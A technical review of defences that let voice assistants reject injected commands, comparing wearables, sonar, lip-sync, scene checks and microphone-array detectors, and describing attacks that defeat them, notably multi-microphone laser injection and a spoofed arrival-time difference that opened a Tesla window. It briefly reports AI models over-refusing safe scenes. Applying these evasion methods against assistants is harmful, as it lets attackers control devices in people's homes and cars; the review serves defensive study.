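In a harder test, an attacker replayed the user's voice to the assistant while the user was speaking near the watch somewhere else. Wang and colleagues found an 87 to 91 percent chance that a random genuine command scored higher than a random attack, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With the better watch, a threshold that let 10 percent of the attacks through accepted 91 to 93 percent of genuine commands. These error rates are no better than those of the better array detectors on ReMASC, and they don't match the paper's headline figure of 97 percent of attacks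 detected. But an absent user would usually be silent, which is closer to the easy test.

WearID did well against commands that people hear as noise. The researchers played 100 of them at full volume from 25 cm away, and the typical correlation was 0 to 0.05, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for genuine commands. To test ultrasonic injection, they played a tone sweeping from 15 to 25 kHz, and the watches didn't respond. But the tone carried no speech, so the test can't show whether distortion in a motion sensor might recover a real injected command.

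In 2019, several of the same researchers used a motion sensor to detect noise-like commands without any wearable. Their system plays the received command through a loudspeaker next to a motion sensor and examines how the surface vibrates. A distorted command can have the acoustic features that a speech recogniser uses and still shake the surface differently from normal speech. A clean replay would probably go undetected, since its recording is nearly the same as a recording of the live voice.

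### Echoes from a moving mouth

A device can also watch for a moving mouth without touching the user. VoiceGesture, which Zhang, Tan and Yang, in *Hearing Your Voice is Not Enough* (2017), developed for phones, does this with sound. While the user speaks, the phone's loudspeaker plays a 20 kHz tone and its microphone records the echoes from the face. Movement towards the phone raises the frequency of an echo and movement away lowers it, like the siren of a passing ambulance. The shift is about

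Δ*f* = 2 · *v* · cos *α* · *f*₀ / *c*

where *v* is the speed of the movement, *α* its angle to the direction of the phone, *f*₀ the frequency of the tone and *c* the speed of sound. Lips that move straight towards the phone at 10 cm per second shift the tone by about 12 Hz.

The lips, jaw and tongue move in several directions at different speeds, so their echoes spread over more frequencies than echoes from a loudspeaker's diaphragm, which moves only back and forth. People also differ slightly in how they form the same sound. VoiceGesture stores the echo pattern of a user's passphrase and compares later attempts with it.

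In tests with 21 people and three types of phone, VoiceGesture had an equal error rate of about 1 percent. Zhang, Tan and Yang considered both simple playback and an attacker who plays the recording from a distant loudspeaker while silently mouthing the passphrase at the phone, possibly after practising with a video of the victim. A detector that checked only for a moving mouth would accept this second attack, so VoiceGesture relies on differences between people to stop it.

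VoiceGesture's method would be hard to use in a smart speaker. It checks a known passphrase, while an assistant has to accept new sentences. The echo would also be weaker, because VoiceGesture's phone is at the user's ear or in front of their mouth, and the energy of an echo from a small object falls with the fourth power of the distance. Moving the device from 10 cm to 2 metres away would weaken the echo by a factor of 160,000.

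A moving mouth causes small changes in wireless signals, and *WiVo* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2018) checks whether those changes match the voice. *Liveness Detection for Voice User Interface via Wireless Signals in IoT Environment* (Meng, Zhu and colleagues) describes a follow-up system, WSVA, which uses the signals that smart-home devices already send, so the user doesn't have to carry anything.

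Wi-Fi can measure lip movements only coarsely because its wavelength is 6 cm at 5 GHz. If the lips move by 5 mm, the path of the reflected signal changes by up to 1 cm, or a sixth of a wavelength. An arm that moves by 30 cm changes its path by up to ten wavelengths and reflects far more of the signal. This explains why WiVo works only when the user's face is close to the receiver's antennas, and why other activity in the room disturbs it.

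Millimetre-wave radar uses much shorter waves, such as the 3.9 mm waves of a 77 GHz car radar. The same 5 mm movement then changes the path by more than two and a half wavelengths. Even a vibration of a hundredth of a millimetre shifts the phase of the echo by about 2 degrees, so such a radar could in principle replace VAuth's wearable by measuring throat vibrations from a distance. Its beam can also be narrow enough to single out one person. But the radar would need a clear view of that person, so a user who turns away or walks behind a cupboard could lose access to the assistant.

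A moving mouth is weaker evidence of speech than a vibrating throat. Someone may be chewing or talking on the phone when a loudspeaker plays a command, so the check has to compare the movement with the words. This comparison is limited because different sounds can look alike. For example, "pat", "bat" and "mat" involve nearly the same visible movements, since the lips close for "p", "b" and "m". An attacker with the right equipment might also replay the sensing signal along with the voice, so that the receiver detects movements that match the command.

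### Comparing where the voice and the user are

A voice assistant can also check whether a command came from a place where there is a person. *Using Sonar for Liveness Detection to Protect Smart Speakers against Remote Attackers* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a remote attacker who has hacked a television, baby monitor or other device with a loudspeaker in the victim's home. Such an attacker usually doesn't know where the devices stand or where the user is sitting.

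Their system, Speaker-Sonar, runs on a Raspberry Pi with eight microphones and an ordinary loudspeaker. The loudspeaker constantly plays seven tones between 18 and 20.4 kHz, spaced 400 Hz apart. A person who walks towards the device at 1 metre per second shifts the echo of a 19 kHz tone by about 111 Hz, which puts it well clear of the neighbouring tones. (Lee and colleagues give 156 Hz, which doesn't agree with their own formula.)

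Speaker-Sonar subtracts the sound of the room at rest and removes the tones themselves. It then uses differences in arrival time between the microphones to find the direction of the remaining echoes. A person's arms and body produce echoes from slightly different directions, so Speaker-Sonar gets a range of angles, up to 30 degrees wide at 1 metre. It finds the voice's direction in the same way and accepts the command if that direction falls within this range.

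Speaker-Sonar can't detect slow movements. It measures frequency in steps of 11.7 Hz and ignores the three steps on either side of each tone, where the tone would hide an echo. The smallest usable shift is therefore about 47 Hz, or 0.42 metres per second, which agrees with the limit of 0.4 that the team reported. Lips usually move more slowly than this, so Speaker-Sonar can detect that somebody walked or waved, but not that they spoke.

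For people who sit still, the system stores the direction of their last movement. It deletes this direction when it detects them leaving or, by default, after five minutes without detectable movement. They then have to wave at the device before giving a command.

Eleven people tested Speaker-Sonar in a living room. They walked in, stood or sat down, and spoke from 1 to 2 metres away. Speaker-Sonar rejected 4 to 10 percent of their commands and accepted 2 to 6 percent of attacks from a loudspeaker 135 degrees away from them. When the researchers did the same test themselves, overall accuracy fell from 91 percent at 2 metres to 32 percent at 2.5 metres because the echoes became too weak. This is a serious limit, since more than a third of the smart speaker owners in the team's survey said they talked to the device from more than 2 metres away.

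The team also played attacks through four loudspeakers in the user's room, which they controlled from another room. Speaker-Sonar rejected all 50 commands sent while nobody was in range and all 50 sent while the user walked around. It also rejected every command in an hour-long test in which the user came and went and the attacker could send up to 120 commands.

The hour-long test is weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests, because the commands came from only four places and could succeed only when the user lined up with one of them. Speaker-Sonar accepts a voice from any direction with recent movement. If a person's movements cover 30 degrees, a loudspeaker in a random direction has a one in 12 chance of lining up with that person. With three people in different parts of the room, the chance rises to one in four. Speaker-Sonar ignores movement near the floor, but a cat on the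 sofa could still add another direction.

Speaker-Sonar also blocks a direction after several rejected commands. Someone who has been reading quietly on the sofa might have a command refused, repeat it twice and find that the device no longer accepts commands from the sofa.

Blue, Abdullah and colleagues (2018), in *2MA*, use the user's phone to find out where the user is. The name stands for two-microphone authentication, since both the phone and the assistant record the command. The assistant calculates the direction of the sound from

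*θ* = arccos( *c* · *τ* / *d* )

where *d* is the distance between two of its microphones and *τ* the difference in arrival time. With microphones 7 cm apart and a difference of 0.1 milliseconds, the angle is about 61 degrees. Together with a measurement from the phone, this gives a rough location, and 2MA accepts the command only if it came from near the phone.

The two devices' recordings also have to match. Each device turns every second of sound into a 512-bit digest that changes only slightly when there is more noise. In one example, the digests of two people saying the same sentence differed in 29.9 percent of their bits, while those of one person saying two different sentences differed in 49.9 percent, about as many as chance would produce. The digest therefore identifies the words rather than the voice. The phone adds the time and a code based on a secret key it shares with the assistant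 to its message, so an attacker can't forge a message or reuse an old one.

If the user has gone out with the phone, it doesn't pick up a command played at home, so the digests don't match. If the user is in the room, the phone picks up the attack too, and only the location of the sound's source can reveal it. Blue and colleagues report that 2MA narrows the source down to a cone of less than 30 degrees with no false acceptances. They also tested it with distorted and inaudible commands from three other research teams. At 3 metres, a 30-degree cone is 1.6 metres wide, so a loudspeaker on the table next to the user could still be inside it.

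### Attackers close to the user

The table shows how each system is expected to behave when the attack comes from close by, or when the user has left the wearable or phone behind. Most entries are inferred from how the systems work, because the researchers tested only a few of these cases.

| System | Loudspeaker half a metre from a silent user | Another person speaking next to the user | Wearable or phone left behind |
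|---|---|---|---|
| VAuth | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses every command |
| WearID | Refuses | Refuses, unless very close to the watch | Refuses nearly every command |
| VoiceGesture | Refuses | Refuses | Doesn't apply, since the user speaks to the phone |
| Speaker-Sonar | Accepts if the directions match | Accepts | Works as usual |
| 2MA | Accepts if the loudspeaker is in the cone | Accepts if the person is in the cone | Accepts voices near the phone |

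A hacked phone is a particular problem for Speaker-Sonar and 2MA because a phone in the user's hand is always in the same direction as the user, while a television is only there by chance. Lee and colleagues expect a user who hears an audible command to stop it, but this may not help if the user is asleep or wearing headphones, or if the command is hidden in a song.

The same weakness helps people who speak through a speech synthesiser. VAuth would reject their commands because their skin doesn't vibrate with the words, and VoiceGesture would reject them because their lips don't move. A synthesiser attached to a wheelchair is in the same place as its user, so Speaker-Sonar could accept its speech, as long as the user moves enough for the sonar to detect.

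VAuth has more difficulty when two people talk at once than when the user is silent or an attacker speaks alone. The microphone records both voices, while the accelerometer picks up only the wearer's. If the other voice reaches the microphone with *k* times the energy of the wearer's, the correlation falls by a factor of √(1 + *k*). In one example from Feng and colleagues, matching speech had a correlation of 0.52. A second voice of equal loudness would reduce this to 0.37, and one with four times the energy to 0.23, which is below the limit of 0.25.

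This helps against an attacker who plays a command over the user's speech. The attacker's voice has to be loud enough for the recogniser to pick out, but raising its volume worsens the match. A voice as loud as the user's might still pass the correlation test, although it would fail at the stricter limit of 0.4 mentioned in the security analysis. The same calculation predicts that VAuth will refuse genuine commands if someone else is talking closer to the smart speaker than the wearer is. The study didn't test two people talking at once.

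The assistant also needs a rule for users without a working sensor. Refusing all their commands would shut out guests, children and anyone whose battery has run out, but skipping the check would let an attacker wait until the wearable is off. Feng and colleagues suggest exempting questions about the time or weather from the check, but this helps guests only with harmless requests.

2MA treats the phone's location as the user's. Blue and colleagues assume that users always have their phones with them. But at home, people leave their phones on chargers and kitchen counters, and a phone next to a radio would make commands from the radio look genuine.

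### Constant ultrasound

Speaker-Sonar has to play its tones all day to keep track of where people last moved. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the sound could disturb people and pets, an objection that other constant ultrasonic defences also face, but they offer no remedy. They limited the number of tones because ordinary loudspeakers produce audible by-products when they play many at high volume. Fewer tones don't help dogs and cats, which hear well above 20 kHz, or young people who can hear the lowest tones.

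Playing the tones only after the wake word would greatly reduce the exposure. But the sonar would then miss people walking in and sitting down, so they would have to wave every time they gave a command. An assistant could require the wave only for sensitive commands, such as unlocking a door, where the extra effort may be reasonable. VoiceGesture needs its tone only for the few seconds it takes the user to speak the passphrase, and checks based on Wi-Fi or radar emit no sound.

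## Checking a command against what cameras see

Camera images can be used to check a command in two ways. A lip check compares the sound with the movements of a visible mouth to test whether that mouth produced it, whatever the words mean. This requires no skin contact or ultrasound. A scene check tests whether the command makes sense in the road or room where it would take effect, so nobody's face needs to be visible.

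Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car says "stop" in the middle of a motorway. A lip check accepts the command because the passenger's lips formed the word, but a scene check rejects it. If an attacker instead injects "stop" as the car approaches a red light, the lip check rejects the command because nobody's mouth moved, but the scene check accepts it.

### Scoring the match between lips and sound

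Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, used a neural network called SyncNet to measure how well a voice fits a mouth. SyncNet converts five video frames, about a fifth of a second, into a list of numbers, and does the same for a short piece of sound. The closer the two lists, the better the match. It then shifts the sound by up to a second in either direction and calculates the distance *d* at each shift *k*:

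confidence = median of *d*(*k*) − minimum of *d*(*k*)

In an invented example, the distance is about 12 at most shifts but drops to 5 at the right one, so the confidence is 7. If the sound is unrelated to the lip movements, no shift stands out, and the distances might range from 11 to 13, for a confidence of about 1. A genuine recording should have high confidence at a shift close to zero.

Ma and colleagues wanted to protect speech recognisers that use lip movements as well as sound. They assumed an attacker who knows the recogniser's internals and adds small disturbances to both the sound and the video, and they expected these disturbances to weaken the match between the two. They attacked one recogniser trained on single words from BBC programmes and another trained on six-word sentences such as "place blue at p one again".

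SyncNet gave a random genuine clip higher confidence than a random attacked one 74 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the attack. Louder disturbances were easier to detect. The 99 percent figure was for a crude attack that changed the clip in a single step, and the recogniser still got about 10 percent of the words right. With a more careful attack that worked in many small steps, it got almost none right, but the detection figure for the quietest version was only 77 percent. The attacks were also not designed to keep SyncNet's confidence high, which an attacker who knew about it could do.

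These attacks differ from most attacks on voice assistants. Someone with a loudspeaker or an ultrasonic emitter can't alter the camera's pixels, and usually plays a command unrelated to the user's lip movements. That mismatch should be easier to detect than a faint disturbance added to speech that otherwise matches.

### A newer detector for replaced speech

In *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested unrelated speech by taking videos of people talking and replacing the sound with other words, spoken by the same person or by someone else. In a harder version, software called Wav2Lip also redrew the mouth to fit the new words.

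Their detector, C-MIND, looks only at the mouth region. For each moment it takes a list of numbers *a* from the sound and a list *v* from the lips, and passes four things to a classifier:

( *a*, *v*, *a* · *v*, |*a* − *v*| )

The product is large where the two lists agree, and the difference is large where they don't. Comparing sound and lips moment by moment was essential, because a version that summarised the whole clip first caught only about 6 percent of the videos with replaced sound.

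| Test videos | Correct, C-MIND | Correct, ten human viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 99.1% | 91.6% |
| Sound replaced, different speaker | 95.6% | 86.6% |
| Sound replaced, same speaker | 95.9% | 88.4% |
| Mouth redrawn too, different speaker | 95.0% | 37.2% |
| Mouth redrawn too, same speaker | 93.4% | 35.0% |

The rows with replaced sound are the closest to an attack on a voice assistant. C-MIND caught about 96 percent of these and refused 0.9 percent of the genuine videos. At that rate, a household giving 20 commands a day would have one refused about every five days. C-MIND's average accuracy was only 3 percentage points lower on people outside the training data, compared with 7 to 12 points lower for the array detectors. Like VAuth, C-MIND compares two recordings of the same moment.

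Video in which software has redrawn the speaker's mouth is a greater concern when the assistant receives a video file or call, or when an attacker can hold a screen in front of the camera. C-MIND's accuracy fell to 82.8 percent on videos from a mouth-redrawing tool whose output was not in its training data.

Zong and colleagues also ran their own version of SyncNet, which accepted 25.6 percent of the genuine videos and 20.9 percent of those with replaced sound. Moving the threshold would not help much, since the two rates are so close. The poor result may be partly due to the clips being at most two seconds long, but many voice commands are no longer than that. They did not test background noise or heavily compressed video, and a smart display on a kitchen counter would have noise and a worse view of the mouth.

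### When the mouth is silent or out of sight

In many attacks the user isn't speaking, so the relevant task is active speaker detection, which *AVA-ActiveSpeaker* (2019) defines as deciding which of the visible people, if any, are speaking at a given time.

Wang and Van hamme (2026), in *Beyond Visible Speakers*, report scores of 96.8 percent on the AVA collection and 88.8 percent on the UniTalk collection, where 100 percent would mean ranking every speaking face above every silent one. For speakers the camera can't see, they add a stored sample of each person's voice. This is useful for labelling a meeting, but it would let in a replay attack played off camera.

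An attacker who controls only the sound seems to have little influence over an active speaker detector. In *Push-Pull*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) attacked a detector whose internals they knew, using samples it had classified correctly. Small changes to the sound lowered its score from 100 to 99 percent, while changes to the video lowered it to 77 percent and changes to both lowered it to 65.2 percent. However, the changes were meant to be imperceptible, so the test doesn't cover a loud command from a television while the user is chewing.

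An AI model with a camera does not necessarily check whether the sound matches the video. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) altered only the sound in videos to attack models that answer questions about them. Their strongest attack made 96 percent of previously correct answers wrong in one set of questions, although the video still showed what was happening, but only 14 percent in another set about musical performances. The attacker had to know the model's internals, and the attacks worked poorly on other models. A model trained to answer questions can rely on whichever input makes answering easier, whereas a lip check is trained to detect mismatches between speech and lip movements.

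Google has already put active speaker detection in a home device. *Look and Talk* (Nguyen and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a feature that lets people talk to the Nest Hub Max, a smart display with a camera, without a wake word. The display first checks that a person whose face is enrolled is within about 1.5 metres and looking at the screen. A small network then uses five video frames and half a second of sound to detect whether that person is speaking. Further checks test whether the voice matches the enrolled one and whether the words sound like a request.

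This feature is close to what a lip check for security would need, but Google built it for convenience. It replaces the wake word only for people who turn it on, and the wake word still works, so an attacker can begin with "Hey Google". Requiring the visual check for every command would block commands from anyone in the next room or facing away from the display. Google's help page tells users to keep looking at the camera while they speak, which is awkward for someone preparing food.

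### Matching commands to traffic signs

The main evidence on scene checks comes from two studies of cars. In *Robust Sensor Fusion Algorithms Against Voice Command Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guan, Zheng and colleagues (2021) took recordings of the words "go", "left", "right" and "stop" from a public collection and paired each word with 300 photographs of German traffic signs that had the same meaning. To simulate attacks, they randomly mismatched words and signs, such as "stop" with a sign for turning right.

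Several neural networks learned to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. The best was about 99 percent accurate without attacks and 89.2 percent accurate under attack. Guan and colleagues describe this as reducing the success rate of attacks to roughly 10 percent. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because the team tested the networks after every round of training and reported the best result.

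The study simulated attacks by pairing ordinary recordings of people speaking with the wrong picture, without using ultrasound. In principle this makes the check more general, since a mismatched command looks equally suspicious whether it arrives by ultrasound, laser or loudspeaker. But real injected speech contains some distortion, and the study doesn't show whether the network would still recognise the words.

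### Matching "stop" and "go" to the road ahead

The 2023 study replaced the signs with road scenes from an Audi data set, using one image each from a front-left and a front-right camera. Guan and colleagues again used ordinary recordings, this time only of "go" and "stop". They chose the images by the car's speed and had people help with the labelling, which produced 4,000 pairs.

| Car's speed | Command in the pair | Correct decision |
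|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | "Go" | Refuse |
| 5–10 km/h | "Go" | Accept |
| 15–20 km/h | "Stop" | Accept |
| 25 km/h or more | "Stop" | Refuse |

The best network made the correct decision for 92.25 percent of pairs. But each range of speeds appears with only one command, so a network could get every answer right from the images alone by learning which views call for refusal. The 2021 pairs don't have this problem, because the same sign can appear with the right word or a wrong one. Playing "stop" with the slow scenes that now appear only with "go" would help show whether the 2023 network uses the sound. The study reports neither this test nor one with the sound removed.

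It is also questionable whether the labels reflect safety. A car stopped at a light that has just turned green should accept "go", yet every pair at 0 km/h is labeled unsafe. Since a car already measures its own speed, a simple rule could reproduce these labels without any camera.

### Early and late fusion

The 2023 study compared two ways of combining the sound with the images. In early fusion, the network joins the features from the sound and both cameras, and a single classifier makes the decision. In late fusion, one classifier scores the sound, another scores the images, and the system combines the two scores. The study tested each design with two common ways of describing sound, the mel spectrogram and a more compact summary called MFCC.

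| Design | Sound features | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | Mel spectrogram | 92.25% | 6.21 |
| Early fusion | MFCC | 91.50% | 5.71 |
| Late fusion | Mel spectrogram | 90.00% | 6.97 |
| Late fusion | MFCC | 92.00% | 3.01 |

If the test set was a tenth of the 4,000 pairs, which would fit the rounding of these figures, the best and worst designs differ by nine pairs, too few to show that one design is better.

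There is a more basic reason to expect late fusion to fail at this task. Suppose the sound classifier gives each word a score *u*, the image classifier gives each view a score *v*, and the system accepts a command if the sum is above a threshold *t*. It should accept "go" on a clear road and "stop" at a red light:

*u*(go) + *v*(clear) > *t* and *u*(stop) + *v*(red) > *t*

It should also refuse the opposite pairs:

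*u*(go) + *v*(red) ≤ *t* and *u*(stop) + *v*(clear) ≤ *t*

The first line adds up to more than 2*t*, and the second to at most 2*t*. Both totals contain the same four scores, so no scores can satisfy all four conditions. A system that adds or averages separate scores therefore can't check whether a word fits a view. If the late-fusion design works this way, its 92 percent accuracy is further evidence that the test didn't require the network to compare the word with the view.

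### What the calibration measurements add

A detector reports how confident it is in each decision, and a car could use this to ask the passenger when it is unsure. This only works if the confidence is realistic. The expected calibration error sorts decisions into *M* groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

error = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) · | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

Here *n*ₘ is the number of decisions in group *m* and *n* is the total. If a network's confidence in a group of decisions is 98 percent but only 92 percent of them are right, the gap for that group is 6 points. The early-fusion networks were overconfident by about this much. Confidence matched accuracy most closely in late fusion with MFCC features, which had an error of 3.01, and the team preferred it partly for this reason. But late fusion with the other sound features had the largest error, 6.97,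 so the design alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Guan and colleagues also ran each network 100 times with some of its units randomly switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. Answers that vary widely indicate high uncertainty. Both measurements apply only to data like the test pairs, so a network that is well calibrated on clean recordings of "stop" can still give a wrong answer with high confidence when the recording is distorted.

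### Does the scene reveal an attack?

A scene check can stop an attack only if the injected command conflicts with what the cameras show, and an attacker can often avoid such a conflict. In the 2021 study's example, the attacker drives close behind the victim and can see much the same road, so they could easily wait to inject "stop" or "left" until it fits the scene. Even an attacker who picked one of the four commands at random would match the sign a quarter of the time.

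Many situations also allow several commands. *Language2Drive* (2026), a test of whether driving models follow passengers' instructions, gives a model two feasible instructions in the same situation, to turn left in one run and to go straight on in the other. If the passenger wants to go straight on and an attacker injects "turn left", the front cameras' images can't reveal which command is genuine.

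Genuine commands may also conflict with what the cameras see. A passenger who feels ill or notices smoke inside the car may need it to stop on a road that looks clear. A system that followed the labels in the 2023 study would refuse "stop" at 25 km/h or more, which includes much ordinary city driving. *Vision and Language* (2026) warns that over-cautious behaviour can be unsafe, and suggests treating instructions as soft constraints that the car rechecks as the scene changes.

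Newer driving systems apply this idea to the action instead of the source of the command. In one example from *SafeDriveVLA* (2026), a model is told to turn left at 8 metres per second without stopping. It starts to comply, then abandons the turn when the speed would lead to a collision with a white vehicle. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) describes a system that blocked all 23 unsafe requests in a set of 138 commands and none of the safe ones. Some of the unsafe requests, such as one to run a red light, are unsafe from the words alone. When the system predicted which possible manoeuvres would be dangerous in replayed real traffic, it recognised 92.7 percent of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms for 10 percent of the others.

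Such a system limits the damage an injected command can do, but it would still carry out one that looks harmless. It can also help when there is no attacker. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) reports that a driver in China asked a Lynk & Co car to turn off its reading lights. The car turned off its headlights instead, at night on a highway, and crashed into a barrier. A lip check would have accepted the command, since the driver really spoke. Comparing the intended action with the dark road could have prevented the crash. *“师傅停止下雨”登上热搜背后* (Huang, 2026), a Chinese news report on faulty car assistants, describes a simpler measure that also could have prevented it. The manufacturer sent out an update that lets drivers turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving.

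### Commands with nothing to see

The driving commands "stop" and "left" refer to things in front of the car, but most commands in a home have no such visible counterpart. The table gives some invented examples.

| Command | View that might count against it | Attack that would still pass | Genuine command it might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn on the oven" | An empty kitchen | Playing it while someone is cooking | Preheating the oven from the sofa |
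| "Turn off the lights" | People reading | Playing it when the room is empty | Starting a film |
| "Unlock the front door" | A stranger outside | Sending someone dressed as a courier | Letting in a new plumber |
| "Order more coffee" | Perhaps a full cupboard | Playing it at almost any time | Stocking up for guests |
| "Send my brother a message" | None | Playing it at any time | None |

A camera is almost no help in checking purchases and messages, which are among the commands an attacker is most likely to want to send. A door camera can show who is outside, but not whether the household wants to let them in.

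When a command's safety depends on what is in the room, the assistant still has to judge the scene correctly. In *Multimodal Situational Safety*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave AI models household instructions with pictures of situations where following them would be safe or unsafe. Heating food in a microwave, for example, is unsafe if there is a knife in it. The models mostly complied in both cases. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recognised only 13.4 percent of the unsafe household situations. Asking the models to consider safety explicitly helped them recognise more unsafe situations, but also made them object to more of the safe ones.

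*MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) added sound to the pictures and also found many false alarms. Gemini Flash 2.5 recognised 84.6 percent of scenes that threatened property damage, but also judged about 41 percent of the comparable safe scenes to be unsafe. Most of the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may judge scenes far better. But even perfect judgement of a scene would not identify who gave the command.

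## When agreement between sensors is evidence, and when it is not

Array detectors, wearables and cameras all let some attacks through and reject some genuine commands, so a manufacturer might combine two of them. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining their results and on whether the same attack can get past both.

### Two checks and two rules

Suppose two checks each miss 5 percent of attacks and refuse 2 percent of genuine commands. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more or less likely. A strict rule refuses a command if either check objects:

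missed attacks = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

refused commands = 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96%

A lenient rule refuses a command only if both checks object:

missed attacks = 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

refused commands = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%

The last column of the table applies these rates to a household that gives 20 genuine commands a day.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Genuine commands refused | Refusals in 500 days |
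|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 5% | 2% | 200 |
| Strict | 0.25% | 3.96% | 396 |
| Lenient | 9.75% | 0.04% | 4 |

As before, suppose the household faces one attack in 500 days. Adding a second check under the strict rule raises the chance of stopping it from 95 to 99.75 percent but causes 196 more refusals, or about 4,100 for each extra attack stopped. The lenient rule looks far better by this measure, with four refusals and a 90 percent chance of stopping the attack.

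However, an attacker who knows that the assistant uses the lenient rule needs to fool only the weaker check, rather than both as under the strict rule. The lenient rule is therefore better suited to sounds that nobody designed to deceive the assistant, such as a television advertisement.

In *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, Daugman derives the same formulas for identity tests and warns against pairing a strong test with a weak one. In his example, the weak test makes one error in 100 decisions and the strong test one in 1,000. Given 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users, the strong test alone makes 200 errors. If both tests must accept a user, the pair makes 1,100 errors, accepting one impostor and refusing 1,099 genuine users.

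The example counts all errors equally, which is too simple for a voice assistant because unlocking the door for a burglar is worse than making someone repeat a command. But it shows why a manufacturer can't just add an array detector with a high false rejection rate to a good wearable. Daugman's remedy is to loosen the weak test's threshold so that it seldom rejects a genuine user.

### Mistakes with a common cause

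The figure of 0.25 percent holds only if the mistakes are independent. If the two checks miss shares *a* and *b* of the attacks, and their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, then

share missed by both = *a* · *b* + *ρ* · √( *a*(1 − *a*) · *b*(1 − *b*) )

If two checks each miss 5 percent of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss 0.25 percent of attacks. A correlation of 0.2 between their misses raises that to 1.2 percent, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 2.6 percent. At a correlation of 1, both checks miss the same 5 percent, so the second check stops no additional attacks.

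Correlation between false rejections is less harmful. If a noisy room makes both checks refuse the same genuine commands, the strict rule's false rejection rate falls from 3.96 percent towards 2 percent.

A correlation measured on a mixed set of attacks can still understate the risk. Suppose one attack in 25 uses a method that always fools both checks. This method adds only 4 percentage points to the miss rate in the test, but an attacker who uses only this method will get through every time.

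The microphones in an array are especially likely to share a weakness, because they usually have the same design and sit in the same case. For example, researchers first proposed comparing microphones as a defence against laser injection, but later found a way to make the microphones agree during an attack.

### One beam, one microphone

*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020) introduced laser injection against voice assistants. The team tested 17 devices, all with several microphones, and aimed the laser at only one microphone on each. Every device accepted the injected commands. The team concluded that assistants at the time did not require the signals from their microphones to match.

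Light Commands suggested that manufacturers compare the signals from a device's microphones. Sound in a room reaches all of them, while a single narrow laser beam reaches only one and the others pick up just background noise. The EarArray team argued in 2021 that their detector, built to find the uneven loudness of ultrasound, could also detect this difference.

The features EarArray uses support the argument. In an invented example with five microphones, a single beam might produce powers of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which have a range of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Both values are higher than in the earlier example of an ultrasonic command, so a single beam is even easier to tell from a voice than ultrasound is.

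If light reaches all five microphones equally, the range and standard deviation drop to zero and the command looks like a voice. When Sugawara and colleagues proposed the defence, they warned that several lasers or one wide beam might defeat the comparison. They injected commands into a Google Home from about 10 metres away with a beam that covered the whole device. They left building and testing the defence to others.

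*Protecting Voice-Activated Devices from Laser or Electromagnetic Attacks* (Yang, 2020) proposes comparing the signals from a device's microphones. This might detect even a wide beam that lights all the microphones equally, because microphones that respond alike to sound may respond differently to light. The paper also proposes checking whether a user is near the device. The comparison depends on how much the microphones in one product differ, and it offers less protection if the attacker can adjust the light on each microphone separately.

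### Light on every microphone

Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Laser-Based Command Injection Attacks on Voice-Controlled Microphone Arrays*, delivered light to several microphones at once. They reported success on all 29 device models they tried, including the iPhone 15, the first HomePod and the Tesla Model Y. Of these, 22 had microphone arrays, and 18 responded only when light reached more than one microphone. One of the 29 was a bare sensor module without an assistant, where success meant that a listener could recognise a song's melody.

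The team examined one smart speaker with six microphones more closely, using three commands. The speaker woke up and carried out the command when light hit five or six microphones, or four that were next to each other. With four scattered microphones, or any three, it woke up but did not carry out the command. With fewer than three, it did not respond.

This speaker therefore already required most of its microphones to receive the command, although perhaps not for security. If the device simply averages its channels, a signal that reaches one of six microphones is weakened by about 16 dB, compared with 3.5 dB for a signal that reaches four. Averaging alone would not explain why four neighbouring microphones worked better than four scattered ones, so the speaker probably also processes neighbouring channels together.

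Manufacturers may also have strengthened their products after 2020. Three models that both teams tested needed more light in the later study. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a response to the earlier disclosure, but differences in equipment could also explain it.

Some in-car assistants compare a command's arrival times at two microphones to determine where the speaker is sitting, and may accept it only from the front seats. Shi and colleagues opened a window of a Tesla by sending a command from outside the car that reproduced the time difference of a voice from an accepted seat. The location check is reliable only if sound from elsewhere cannot produce that difference.

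The attack on several microphones has practical limits. The attacker has to know the microphone layout, which they can learn by buying the same model, and has to aim at several small openings at once. In the team's drone demonstration, the range was about 2.5 metres, compared with 110 metres for a single beam in the 2020 study. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that precise aiming remains difficult.

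### Would an array detector notice?

Shi and colleagues defeated location checks built into commercial products. They did not test their attack against EarArray, ArrayID or VoShield, and neither did the studies that introduced those detectors.

A detector modelled on EarArray was tested against a similar attack on a smartphone, in which a laser added a disturbance to the user's speech to change the recogniser's output. The detector was 100 percent accurate when the light reached one microphone and 65.02 percent when it reached two. If half the samples were attacks, guessing would be 50 percent accurate.

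This result is a poor guide to how a six-microphone speaker would perform, because a phone may have no other microphones to compare with the two under attack. The user's real voice was also in every channel, which probably made the disturbance harder to detect than a complete injected command would be in a quiet room. Still, the detector lost most of its usefulness once light reached the second microphone.

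VoShield might do better, because an attacker who sends the same command to two microphones at fixed strengths produces a steady power ratio, as a loudspeaker does. But background noise could disturb the ratio, and an attacker who knew about VoShield could try to imitate the changes a moving mouth causes. A test with several beams would show how much extra work that imitation takes.

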